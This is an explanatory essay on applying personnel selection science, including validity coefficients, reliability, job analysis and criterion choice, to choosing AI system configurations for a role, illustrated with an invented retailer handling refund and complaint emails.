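# Using personnel selection science to choose AI systems for a role

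## Selecting people and selecting AI systems: the basic ideas

Personnel selection is the practice of choosing among job applicants by gathering evidence about how well each would do the job. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century. An organisation choosing an AI system for a role faces the same kind of problem. It has several candidate systems, some test results for each, and no record of how any of them performs in that role.

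Suppose an online retailer wants an AI system to answer emails about refunds and complaints. The five systems on its shortlist score within two points of one another on a general benchmark, which is a standard test of AI ability not designed for any particular role, or an index that averages several such tests. The benchmark may not test skills the emails require, such as applying a returns policy with exceptions or refusing an angry customer without making matters worse. The retailer will ultimately run a configuration, which is a model together with its prompt, tools, settings and surrounding software.

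### Predictors, criteria and correlation

A predictor is any measure, such as a test score, that an organisation collects before choosing a candidate and uses to forecast performance in the role. The criterion is the measure of performance that the predictor is supposed to forecast. *Testing and Assessment* (1999), a U.S. Department of Labor guide for employers, gives the example of a millwright, who maintains machines in a mill. The score on a mechanical skills test is the predictor, and performance in servicing the machines is the criterion.

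Choosing a criterion takes care. The *Air Force Personnel Center Best Practices Guide* (Ployhart, 2021) distinguishes performance, which is what people do on the job, from results, which also depend on things outside their control. The number of complaints the retailer receives is a result because it depends on the courier as well as the replies. The share of replies that an experienced supervisor judges acceptable is closer to performance.

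Suppose the retailer tries each configuration on 100 old emails, then runs all five on a share of its live mail for three months while supervisors judge the replies. The figures below are made up.

| Configuration | General benchmark score | Score on the 100 old emails | Live replies judged acceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 78 |
| B | 89 | 65 | 74 |
| C | 91 | 70 | 84 |
| D | 91 | 75 | 80 |
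| E | 89 | 80 | 89 |

A correlation is a number that measures how closely two columns move together. It runs from −1 (one column falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise steadily together). For the email test, we multiply each configuration's distance from the average on the test by its distance from the average on live replies. A is 10 points below average on the test and 3 below on live replies, which gives 30. The five products add up to 140. We then divide 140 by the square root of 250 × 132, where 250 and 132 are the sums of the squared distances in the two columns, and get about 0.77.

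That number is a validity coefficient, the correlation between predictor scores and criterion scores across candidates. The same calculation for the general benchmark gives 0.04, so in this invented case the benchmark would not have helped to choose among the five. But a single case can change a correlation based on only five a lot. Without E, the email test's coefficient drops from 0.77 to 0.50.

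The retailer collected the test scores first and the criterion afterwards, so its coefficient is evidence of predictive validity, which is how well scores taken before the choice forecast later performance in the role. Employers often save time by testing people who already hold the job and comparing their scores with their current performance, which gives concurrent validity. Ployhart notes that the predictive design takes more time and tracking but supports a stronger conclusion.

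Reliability, a separate matter, is the consistency of a score across repeated runs, test items or raters. A person's score can vary with fatigue, noise in the room, the version of the test or the rater who marks it. The U.S. Department of Labor explains what this means in practice using the standard error of measurement, the margin of error around a single score. If that margin is 2 points and someone scores 91, the person's true score probably lies between 89 and 93. A language model's scores also vary, because it can write a different reply each time it receives the same email. If configuration D scores 75 on one run and 68 on the next, the retailer has little reason to rank it above C.

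A score must be consistent to predict much, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it predicts anything. For example, the retailer could measure the average length of each system's replies very reliably and learn little about whether the refunds were right.

### Where selection research came from

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists began applying their new science in industry, and selecting employees was one of their main interests there, according to Andrew Vinchur's *Work, Psychology, and History*. *Psychological Tests in Business*, an early book on the subject, credits Hugo Münsterberg of Harvard with the first really influential suggestion, in 1913, that industry use tests.

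Münsterberg's best-known case concerned motormen, the drivers of electric streetcars. Accident compensation was costing some companies thirteen per cent of their gross earnings. The test he described in *Psychology and Industrial Efficiency* (Münsterberg, 1913) used twelve cards, each representing a street with a track down the middle. The digits 1, 2 and 3 on either side stood for pedestrians, horses and automobiles, which moved that many squares. Black digits moved parallel to the track and could be ignored. The driver turned a crank to expose each card gradually and called out the points where a red digit would land on the track. The score was the time in seconds plus ten for every danger missed, so lower scores were better.

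Münsterberg then compared men who had driven for twenty years or more with practically no accidents against men who had barely escaped dismissal. He judged the match between test and service record "fairly satisfactory" and advised against relying on a single attempt. The evidence is weak by present standards because all the men already held the job and he chose the weight of ten after looking at the spread of their scores.

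Two of his side observations have held up better than the test. Simple reaction speed did not separate the good drivers from the bad, and he supposed that slow men had already left the service, an early example of what psychologists now call range restriction. He also tried the cards on advanced graduate students in his laboratory. Lower scores were better, and the weakest student scored 275 while the best motorman scored 290, so every student beat every driver. This did not show that the students would be safer streetcar drivers. Whatever the score meant among motormen, it did not carry over to people with very different training, and the same problem may arise when a test designed for humans is used to measure an AI system.

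Mass testing began in the First World War. The US Army gave about 1.5 million men its Alpha test, or the non-verbal Beta test if they could not read English, to decide who could serve, in which job, and who might lead. Official ASVAB, the website of the US military's current entrance test, gives that figure and reports that about 12 million people took the successor test in the Second World War. Large selection programmes were not always backed by evidence. *I-O Psychology from the 1930s to the Twenty-First Century* (Vinchur, 2018) describes the German military's two-day assessment of officer candidates, which combined aptitude tests and group discussions with analysis of handwriting and facial expressions. The military's psychologists made no serious attempt at conventional validation.

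### What professional standards ask for

American professional bodies published joint technical recommendations on testing in 1954, and the documents now in force descend from them. The main one for employment is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). The council of the American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in August 2018.

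The core requirement is evidence that a score supports its intended use. Ployhart stresses that validity belongs to scores and their uses rather than to the test itself. The US Air Force, for example, can use the same officer test to assign people to occupations, predict who will stay and plan training, but each use needs its own evidence. This can be a correlation between scores and later performance. It can also be expert judgment that the test covers the content of the job, which requires a systematic description of the job's tasks. A third kind of evidence concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

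According to the U.S. Department of Labor, any organisation that uses a test, as the retailer would, has the final responsibility for making sure that evidence exists, even when it bought the test from someone else. The Department also says that errors are unavoidable. Some people with good scores will do badly, and some of those an employer turns away would have done well. The case for testing is that it leads to better decisions on average than casual observation or chance.

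### How organisations choose AI systems now

Recent studies, though small, suggest that few people who choose AI systems come close to these standards. For *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), researchers asked 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, from policymakers and managers to data scientists, how the city selects large language models. Even technically proficient staff found leaderboards, the public rankings of models by benchmark score, hard to navigate. Interviewees struggled to work out what a score would mean for their own project, yet they admitted that raw scores would incline them to choose the top scorer over models that might do the practical job equally well and fit the city's other values better.

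Computer scientists do not seem to have a settled method either. The eight researchers in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) had no formal guidance and pieced together their own strategies. One used a vendor's technical documentation to choose a model for analysing video. Seven relied heavily on hands-on trial and error, and gave their own experience more weight than published rankings. Cost drove the choice for five, and one researcher settled for a model that was "not the best, but enough".

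Trying a model on one's own material is a sound instinct, because it is closer to the retailer's email test than to a leaderboard. Informal trials usually lack a fixed set of tasks, repeated runs and a scoring rule written down in advance. Without these, two people can try the same two models and prefer different ones, and neither can show the other why they disagree.

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, also recommends testing models, through a small comparison on the task at hand. It accepts leaderboards as an initial gauge but says that a ranking does not justify selecting or dismissing a model. One reason is contamination, where benchmark questions appear in a model's training data.

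The most formal rules apply to purchases by the US federal government. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It covers contracts solicited from the end of September 2025 onward and excludes national security systems. Agencies should seek demonstrations in scenarios close to the real operating environment, including the characteristics of their own networks. When they evaluate proposals, they must test the systems as far as practicable. OMB also wants agencies to state their requirements in terms of performance, so that they can assess a vendor's claims before awarding the contract.

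For independent evaluations during the contract, OMB requires agencies to use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system processes in use. An agency may let the vendor run the tests where that is most appropriate, but it must then oversee the testing closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

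How far agencies follow these rules is a separate question. The rules also do not require validation. An agency that complies will have test results from before the award and performance data from after it, which are the data needed to calculate a validity coefficient, but OMB does not ask agencies to correlate the two.

### The job interview for an AI system

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI at work, explicitly compares choosing an AI system to hiring in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*. He says companies treat the choice as a decision about technology and cost, and rely on public benchmarks to check that a model is good enough, "if they use any benchmarks at all". He offers no survey to support this, though it fits what the Amsterdam staff described. He accepts that "good enough" will do for some uses, but objects that companies pay a great deal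 to hire people who are better than average, and take special care over anyone who will advise many others, while an AI system may advise hundreds of employees.

Mollick recommends building realistic scenarios from the organisation's own work, running each one several times, having experts assess the results, and comparing the models directly. He expects organisations to repeat this several times a year as new models appear. He thinks that benchmarks, taken together, appear to track some underlying ability. The dispute is over whether the leading systems still differ enough on a given task to matter, in ways a general score does not show.

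Mollick tested one such difference. He wrote a short pitch for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked several models to rate its viability from 1 to 10, ten times each. Each model's ratings were quite consistent across runs, but they varied widely between models, with gaps that Mollick puts at 3 to 4 points. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, both current at the time, gave it lower ratings. Mollick would have given it a 2 or less.

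One Useful Thing reports this test as an illustration, using one idea and one way of asking. The ratings were repeatable, which demonstrates reliability, but their validity is unknown because GuacaDrone does not exist, so no criterion can show which model was right. The test does show that models can have stable leanings on questions of judgement, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

The retailer gets questions like that by email every day. For example, a customer writes that a parcel never came, but the courier's record shows it as delivered. If 2,000 such emails arrive each month, and one configuration grants a refund in 60% of cases and another in 50%, the first grants 200 more refunds a month. Which one the retailer should prefer depends on how generous it wants to be, and it has to decide that before it can use a test to choose between them.

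### Where AI candidates differ from human ones

The comparison with hiring is useful, but AI candidates differ from human ones in ways that change how an organisation should run the selection.

The candidate is a configuration of a model, and the buyer partly decides what that configuration includes. A model with access to the order database and the same model without it are two different candidates, and they may perform very differently on refund emails. A published benchmark score applies to the configuration that the benchmark's operators ran, with their own prompt and settings, and the retailer will run a different one.

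Tests are also much easier to repeat on AI systems than on people. A human applicant tolerates only a few hours of assessment, gets tired, and learns from the first attempt. Münsterberg warned that scores from repeated trials would have to be read differently. The retailer can test each configuration on thousands of emails, starting afresh with each one, provided the system keeps no memory between sessions. The retailer can therefore measure reliability directly, whereas psychologists must often estimate it from one or two sittings.

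However, more testing does not add more candidates. A validity coefficient is a correlation across candidates, and a large employer may have hundreds of hires to compute it from, while the retailer has only five configurations. With ten thousand emails for each configuration, the retailer would know each point's position on the graph very precisely, but it would still be computing the correlation from five points.

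A single selection decision matters more when the system chosen can be copied. Selecting people usually means raising the average quality of a group, whereas one choice of AI system can fill every position. A retailer that hires twenty people for its complaints desk gets twenty different sets of strengths and weaknesses, and a colleague may catch what one of them misreads. If it deploys one AI configuration across the whole inbox, a misreading of the returns policy will recur in every email that triggers it.

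The user can also alter an AI candidate. Employers test for abilities, among other traits. Ployhart, following the US government's occupational database O*NET, describes abilities as enduring attributes of the individual. An employer can train a new hire, but slowly and within limits. If configuration B fails because it overlooks the thirty-day limit on returns, the retailer can add a line to the prompt and test it again that afternoon. A poor result may therefore be a reason to fix a system rather than reject it, and the comparison is fair only if a similar amount of effort has gone into improving each system on the shortlist.

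The maker can also change the system, sometimes without the user's knowledge. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also tells agencies to consider asking for notice of new features. The retailer's results describe the version it tested, so it would need to check whether they still hold after an update.

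## Job analysis: describing the role and the standard of good work

Job analysis is the systematic description of a role's tasks, conditions, demands and standards. Selection psychologists do it before they write or buy a test, because without it they cannot say what the test should contain or what its scores should predict. The retailer, for example, had to choose 100 old emails to test its five configurations. If it had taken them all from a quiet week in February, few would have been about late parcels, which many customers write about in December.

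A job analysis usually starts with a list of the job's tasks. People who know the job rate how often each task comes up and how much it matters, and they describe cases that someone handled very well or very badly. The analyst then uses the tasks and cases to work out what the job requires of whoever does it, and writes down the standard that good work has to meet.

### Listing and rating the tasks

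An analyst can usually start from existing data. The US government's O\*NET database lists 1,016 occupations and has data from workers or occupational experts for 912 of them. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release added new data from workers and experts for 208 occupations, nearly always including ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency.

O\*NET OnLine defines customer service representatives as people who give basic or scripted answers to routine questions and may also resolve general complaints. West Virginia University's *Customer Service Representatives* lists more specific tasks, including settling complaints by refunding money or exchanging goods, comparing disputed merchandise with the invoice, gathering information to judge whether a complaint is valid, and referring unresolved grievances to another department. The retailer can cross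 off two other tasks on the list, reviewing insurance policies and selling extra services.

Task statements like these are broad because they have to fit thousands of employers. The first task O\*NET lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, needed more specific tasks to follow how much of AI research AI systems can do themselves. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sets out a new list of more than sixty tasks for that field.

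The retailer can get the details of the job from its own emails. Two experienced employees could each sort a few hundred emails from different months by type, adding a new type whenever an email fits none of the existing ones. The retailer's old job advertisement would be a worse source. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, a review written for the O\*NET programme, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) argue that employers often write job advertisements as marketing, and that there is no common standard for how fully they describe the work.

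Frequency and importance need separate ratings because they often differ. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six fields of work to pick and rank the five activities that mattered most in their jobs, and to estimate the hours each took. Out of 18 activities, checking ranked third in importance but took 10.2 hours a week, while using a computer took the most time, at 15.7 hours, but ranked fifth in importance.

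A list of separate tasks can also leave out how the tasks interact. Putka and colleagues criticize most research on AI and jobs for this, because it scores each task on its own and then adds up the scores. A customer writing to the complaints desk, for example, may ask for a routine refund and mention in the last line that the charger got hot enough to melt. The employees who sort the emails need a rule for such cases, and a sensible one is to file each email under the most serious issue it raises.

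### Critical incidents

A critical incident is a specific case in which how someone did the work clearly affected the result. The American psychologist John Flanagan developed the critical incident method from studies of military aircrew in the Second World War. The analyst asks experienced workers and supervisors to recall such cases, and records the situation, what the person did and what followed in each one. The analyst leaves out general praise such as "she is good with customers" because nobody can build a test from it.

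Suppose the retailer's supervisors recall two cases. In one, a customer asked for a refund on a heater and mentioned in her second paragraph that it had scorched the carpet. The employee replied warmly within ten minutes, issued the refund and closed the case, but the heater stayed on sale for another three weeks. In the other, a customer said his parcel had never come, although the courier had marked it as delivered. The employee opened the courier's photograph, saw the wrong house number on the door, and sent a replacement that afternoon.

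The first reply would have scored highly on most measures of customer service, but the incident shows that the job requires reading the whole message for signs of danger, including signs the customer hasn't presented as important. The second incident shows that the job also requires checking one piece of evidence against another. No configuration can check a photograph that its tools don't let it open, so the retailer would do better to check the tools before the test to avoid blaming the model for their limits.

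Incidents from human staff will miss some of the ways an AI system can fail. An employee who promises a refund will usually issue it, while a configuration might promise one without entering it in the order system. The retailer should therefore also run a few configurations on old emails and collect incidents from their replies. Some human tasks can also disappear when an AI system does the job. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo a researcher writes to summarise findings for colleagues, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways of sharing what they know.

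### Ability lists made for people

The analyst uses the tasks and incidents to infer what the job demands, usually as a list of abilities and skills. Lists written for people fit AI systems poorly. Prunty and colleagues explain that employers look for attributes that differ between applicants, because they can assume that adults share the basic ones, and that O\*NET's list of skills focuses on those differences. An older list by the psychologist Edwin Fleishman comes closer to basic abilities, but physical abilities feature prominently in it.

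Retailers can assume that a human applicant knows that a parcel left behind a bin is still there when nobody is looking at it, and that "the other one" means the second lamp in the order. An AI system may write fluent English without understanding either. Conversely, some concepts used to describe human abilities may reveal little about AI systems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, put working memory and processing speed in this group. Prunty and colleagues include working memory in their own list, although the two teams share several members, so it is still unclear which abilities belong on such a list.

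Zhou and colleagues propose describing test questions and AI systems on the same scales. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, where a question makes no such demand, to 5 and above. A story puzzle about what a girl believes after someone moves her marble without her knowing might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the written scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

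A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success, provided the question demands no more than that on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. This matters to any buyer whose work is harder or easier than the benchmark.

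An evaluator can also use the scales to forecast whether a system will succeed at a single task. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. In a study of 15 language models published in *Nature* in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that forecasts from demand levels beat the alternatives they tried, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks new to the forecasting method. They forecast success on benchmark questions, though, which differs from success in a job.

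The method rests on the claim, made in the *ADELE technical blog*, that a moderate number of basic capabilities can describe humans, animals and machines alike. The main objection, which Prunty and colleagues raise even though they favour the approach, is that an AI system may do the same task in a different way from a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised routines, while AI systems often succeed at coding by matching statistical patterns. A description of what coding demands of a person may therefore misrepresent what it demands of the system.

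### Matching capability profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues tried to connect such profiles to real work. They began with 18 capabilities, covering memory, control of attention and action, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative ability. They wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for each capability. Most adults would meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority would meet one at level 5.

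Two language models rated the questions from 22 benchmarks on these scales. Their ratings differed so much for two capabilities, attention and remembering to do things later, that the researchers dropped both. Many of the remaining 16 capabilities often appeared in the same questions, so the researchers merged them into eight broader dimensions. The final set had 19,535 questions.

To estimate a system's profile from its right and wrong answers, they used a statistical model that subtracts the demand of each question from the system's capability on every dimension involved. Suppose a system exceeds a question's demand for language by 2 and falls short of its demand for planning by 1. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the average margin would be 0.5, and the chance of success would be 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. If the weakest capability decided everything, the margin would be −1 and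 the chance 27%. The researchers chose a rule in between. It gives a margin of −ln[(e^(−2) + e^1)/2], or about −0.36, and a chance of 41%. (The full model also adds a constant that is the same for all systems.)

The researchers tested this on 20 simulated systems whose true capabilities they had set, and recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses with a correlation of 0.92. The simulated systems followed the same rule the researchers used to analyse them, so the result shows that the arithmetic works but not that real systems follow the rule.

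The six real systems were Google and OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. They had similar profiles, strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak at planning, keeping track of unseen objects and reasoning about how objects interact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest overall, stood out in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. The language scores need some caution for a job that consists of reading and writing emails. Every question required some language ability, but 97% required only level 1 or 2, so the scores are a poor guide to how a system would handle a long and muddled complaint.

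The other half of the study was the survey of 410 employees. For each of their five most important activities, they imagined building a "robot helper", chose the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those capabilities. Putka and colleagues point out that people who know a job well often know too little about AI to judge what it can do there, while AI experts know too little about the job. The survey avoided this problem because employees only had to describe their own work. Their answers were similar across fields. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and practised routines received the most points in nearly every activity, while social abilities received more points in work with clients than in other work.

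Prunty and colleagues then averaged each system's capabilities, using the employees' points as weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. A buyer choosing among these six would therefore have picked the same system without any job analysis. The best general system may be the best for most work, or labels as broad as "communicating" and "problem solving" may be too coarse to show the differences. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because it did not measure how any of the six performed in a job.

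The researchers clearly state another limit of the weights, which is that they show how much a capability matters for a task but not what level of it the task requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task gives language a weight of 0.8 and planning 0.2, and that it needs planning at level 3. A system with 5 in language and 1 in planning averages 4.2, while a system with 4 in both averages 4.0. The first system ranks higher even though it cannot do the task. The researchers could make weak capabilities count for more in the average, but without measuring the requirement they still would not know the minimum level the task needs. They recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot, and they expect the pilot to be carried out.

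They also tested models alone rather than whole configurations, so a profile may not hold once the model can look up the order history. For the retailer, I expect the list of basic capabilities to be more useful than the scores, because it can give ideas for test emails. For example, "keeping track of objects" could be tested with an email about three parcels, one of which the customer has already sent back.

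### Deciding what counts as good work

The last step is to write the standard of good work, and with it the criterion that later tests will try to predict. Most convenient measures of good work have two flaws. They leave out part of what makes the work good (criterion deficiency), and they count things that have nothing to do with how well the candidate did the work (criterion contamination).

| Possible measure | What it leaves out | What it wrongly counts |
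|---|---|---|
| Emails closed per hour | Whether the decision was right | How easy the emails happened to be |
| Customers' star ratings | Missed fraud and needless refunds | Pleasure at a refund that was not due |
| Supervisors' judgement of the reply text | Whether the refund went through | A supervisor's taste in writing style |

Star ratings are the most dangerous of these measures for the retailer, because a configuration that refunded everyone who asked, including fraudsters, would earn excellent ratings. The third measure resembles the one in the earlier example, where supervisors judged whether live replies were acceptable. It works much better if supervisors see the order record next to the reply and have a written standard to judge by.

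Deficiency is harder to notice than contamination because the data don't show what is missing. Putka and colleagues find it throughout the research on AI and jobs, which mostly equates doing a job with doing its tasks. Psychologists have long recognised a second part of job performance, called contextual performance, which is behaviour outside the core tasks that supports the organisation, such as helping a colleague. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this part much less, and suspect that existing studies, by ignoring it, overstate how far AI can automate or assist with whole jobs.

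After the fifth email about a cracked kettle, an employee at the complaints desk walks over to the warehouse and asks what is wrong with the packaging. A configuration that handles each email with no memory of earlier ones could answer forty such customers perfectly and never report the pattern. A criterion that covers only individual replies would not capture this loss. The retailer has to know that the old staff noticed and reported such patterns before it can add a standard for spotting repeated faults or assign that duty to a person or a separate program.

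### The retailer's job analysis

The retailer receives 10,000 emails a month. All the figures below are invented, including the costs, which a real retailer would estimate from past cases.

| Kind of email | Share | Standard for a good reply | Average cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refund | 70% | Applies the returns policy and its exceptions correctly, states the amount and date, and records the refund in the order system | $15 |
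| Disputed delivery | 20% | Checks the courier's record and photograph before deciding, treats similar evidence alike, and explains what happens next | $60 |
| Safety or legal complaint | 8% | Tells the customer to stop using a dangerous product, admits no liability, and passes the case to a named person within an hour | $2,000 |
| Attempted fraud | 2% | Withholds the refund, refers the case to the fraud team, and makes no accusation | $150 |

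If a configuration made errors in 2% of emails of every kind, its 140 errors a month on routine refunds would cost $2,100, its 40 on disputed deliveries $2,400, and its 4 on fraud $600. Its 16 errors on safety and legal complaints would cost $32,000, which is 86% of the total, although these complaints are only 8% of the mail. A plain average over all emails would hide this, because routine refunds would make up 70% of the score.

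The table also shows a weakness in the retailer's first test. A random sample of 100 old emails would contain about eight safety or legal complaints and two attempted frauds, with a 13% chance of containing no fraud. Two configurations could get the same score on such a sample but differ greatly on the emails that are most costly to mishandle. The retailer needs to include many more of the rare kinds than a random sample would contain.

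Some of the entries are uncertain. The 2% for fraud counts only the attempts that somebody noticed. The $2,000 is an average of many complaints that cost almost nothing and a few that could be very expensive. A configuration can also make the opposite mistake to missing fraud, by treating an honest customer as a cheat, and the retailer should count that as an error in whichever row it occurs.

Writing the table may lead the retailer to change the role. It could decide that staff will answer all safety and legal complaints, so the AI system only has to recognise them and hand them over. This task is narrower and easier to test, but missing a complaint would be just as serious.

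### How closely existing AI tests match the work

Once a buyer has a description of the role, they can check whether existing tests cover it. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did this for the US labour market. They collected 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and had a language model match each task to O\*NET's fields of work and work activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches, with about 90% agreement.

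Computing and mathematics, mainly programming, dominated the benchmarks but account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%. Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, so physical labour doesn't fully explain the neglect of these fields. Much of the testing covered getting information and working with computers, while very little covered dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method and a different set of tests, as most of their 20 benchmarks did not require understanding other minds. The retailer would most like to see tests of dealing with people, because its customers are often angry and sometimes lie.

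Wang and colleagues suspect that developers favour tasks that are easy to specify and mark. They also point out that a benchmark can touch on a kind of work without representing it, since many tasks leave out the context that makes the real work difficult. Scores may still be useful when the content doesn't match the job. Münsterberg's cards looked nothing like a street, and a programming test might predict how well a system handles refunds if both depend on the same general ability. Testing that requires data on performance.

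Another way to choose test tasks is to ask workers what they would like to hand over. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 130 tasks in 35 occupations built this way. It uses WORKBank, the survey behind Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each of their O\*NET duties. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 on a five-point scale and favoured those with the largest total wages. They contrast this with GDPval, which selects tasks for their economic value. One GDPval task for reporters is to edit an article from a prepared packet of sources. Reporters most wanted help checking facts against source material, so the JobBench task is to reconcile several years of water-quality data before publication.

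Workers' wishes are useful evidence about which work is tedious and where they would welcome a new system, but they don't measure what the role requires. The retailer's staff might want to give up routine refunds but keep the safety complaints. If the AI system will answer the whole inbox, a test made only of the work they want to give up would leave out the emails where mistakes are most serious.

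JobBench also publishes scores by occupation, but they are weak evidence of how the retailer's candidates would rank in its role, because the main set has only 65 tasks for 35 occupations, fewer than two each on average. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score of the 18 models in the table, 38.9, but scored only 21 on the work of customer service representatives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 had lower overall scores, but both scored 50 on that work. A different result on a single task could have reversed the order of the models for this occupation.

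## How well general tests and benchmarks predict performance in a role

Tests of general mental ability, or intelligence tests, are the best-known example of tests that can predict job performance without resembling the job. Employers can buy them ready-made and give them to applicants for almost any position. They are cheap and put everyone on one scale, and general benchmarks are attractive for the same reasons. Psychologists have conducted thousands of studies of how well intelligence tests predict performance at work. There is much less evidence on AI systems, and most of it concerns how scores on one benchmark relate to scores on others.

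### What the research on people found

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. It used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and corrects for known distortions. Most single studies had covered only 40 to 70 employees, and studies of the same test in the same job gave very different validity coefficients. These differences misled psychologists, who from the 1930s to the late 1970s generally concluded that a test's validity changed from one workplace to the next, for reasons too subtle for job analysis to detect.

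Most of the variation was an artefact, and chance was the largest cause. If a test's true validity is 0.3, a study of 50 employees can easily produce a coefficient anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.53. Studies of AI systems often compare far fewer than 50 candidates.

Schmidt and Hunter's estimates were the usual reference until 2022, when Paul Sackett and his co-authors published lower ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier meta-analyses had corrected wrongly for range restriction. The table gives both sets of estimates for five methods.

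| Selection method | What it involves | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | The same job-related questions for everyone, with a fixed way of scoring | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | Questions on what the job requires people to know | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | A representative part of the job itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | Reasoning with words, numbers and shapes | 0.51 | 0.31 |
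| Integrity test | A questionnaire about honesty and following rules | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The first four revised figures also appear in StudySmart's *Revisiting selection systems*, a set of study notes on the 2023 paper. Some psychologists think the revision went too far, so the true values may lie between the two columns. In both columns, job performance was usually measured by a supervisor's rating.

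In the 1998 estimates, the general test predicted performance about as well as the best job-specific methods, and it could also be used for applicants with no experience. In the 2022 estimates, it ranks below three methods built around the job. That ranking alone is not a reason to drop the general test and use interviews instead. Murphy (2023), in *Interpreting validity evidence*, criticises treating the estimates as a horse race with one winner. An employer can use several methods together, and then it matters what each one adds to the others, which psychologists call incremental validity.

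In the 1998 figures, a work sample on its own predicted performance better than an integrity test did (0.54 against 0.41), but the integrity test added more to a mental ability test. Adding an integrity test raised the combined validity from 0.51 to 0.65, while adding a work sample raised it to 0.63. Integrity scores were unrelated to mental ability, whereas work sample scores partly measured it.

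How well a general test predicts performance also depends on the kind of job, even for people. Schmidt and Hunter's validity figure of 0.51 for mental ability applies to jobs of medium complexity and comes from research on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The same research found validities of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

### What a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5 is worth

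Suppose an employer compares two applicants using only their scores on one test. If the test has no validity, the applicant with the higher score will be the better worker half the time. This rises to about 60% with a validity coefficient of 0.3, and to about 67% with 0.5, which psychologists regard as good. Both percentages assume that scores and performance follow a bell curve.

Small improvements in the odds can be worth a lot when the employer chooses from many candidates or the choice affects a lot of work. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the average gain over choosing at random by multiplying three numbers: the validity coefficient, the standard deviation of performance among the candidates (roughly, how far a typical candidate is from the average), and how many standard deviations above average the chosen candidate scored on the test.

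The best of five candidates scores about 1.16 standard deviations above average on a typical test. Suppose the share of acceptable replies has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among systems the retailer might use. Choosing the top scorer on a test with a validity of 0.3 would then raise the retailer's expected share by 0.3 × 5 × 1.16, or about 1.7 points. A test with a validity of 0.5 would raise it by 2.9 points, and a perfect test by 5.8. On 10,000 emails a month, these gains come to about 170, 290 and 580 more acceptable replies.

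If all five configurations did the job equally well, the standard deviation of their output would be zero and no test would be worth paying for. Human workers differ a lot. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation at 19% of average output in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional ones. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI systems in live roles, so a buyer cannot yet look up whether choosing carefully is likely to be worth the expense.

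### The general factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation the tests share. In the simplest version, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the general factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.85 would have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

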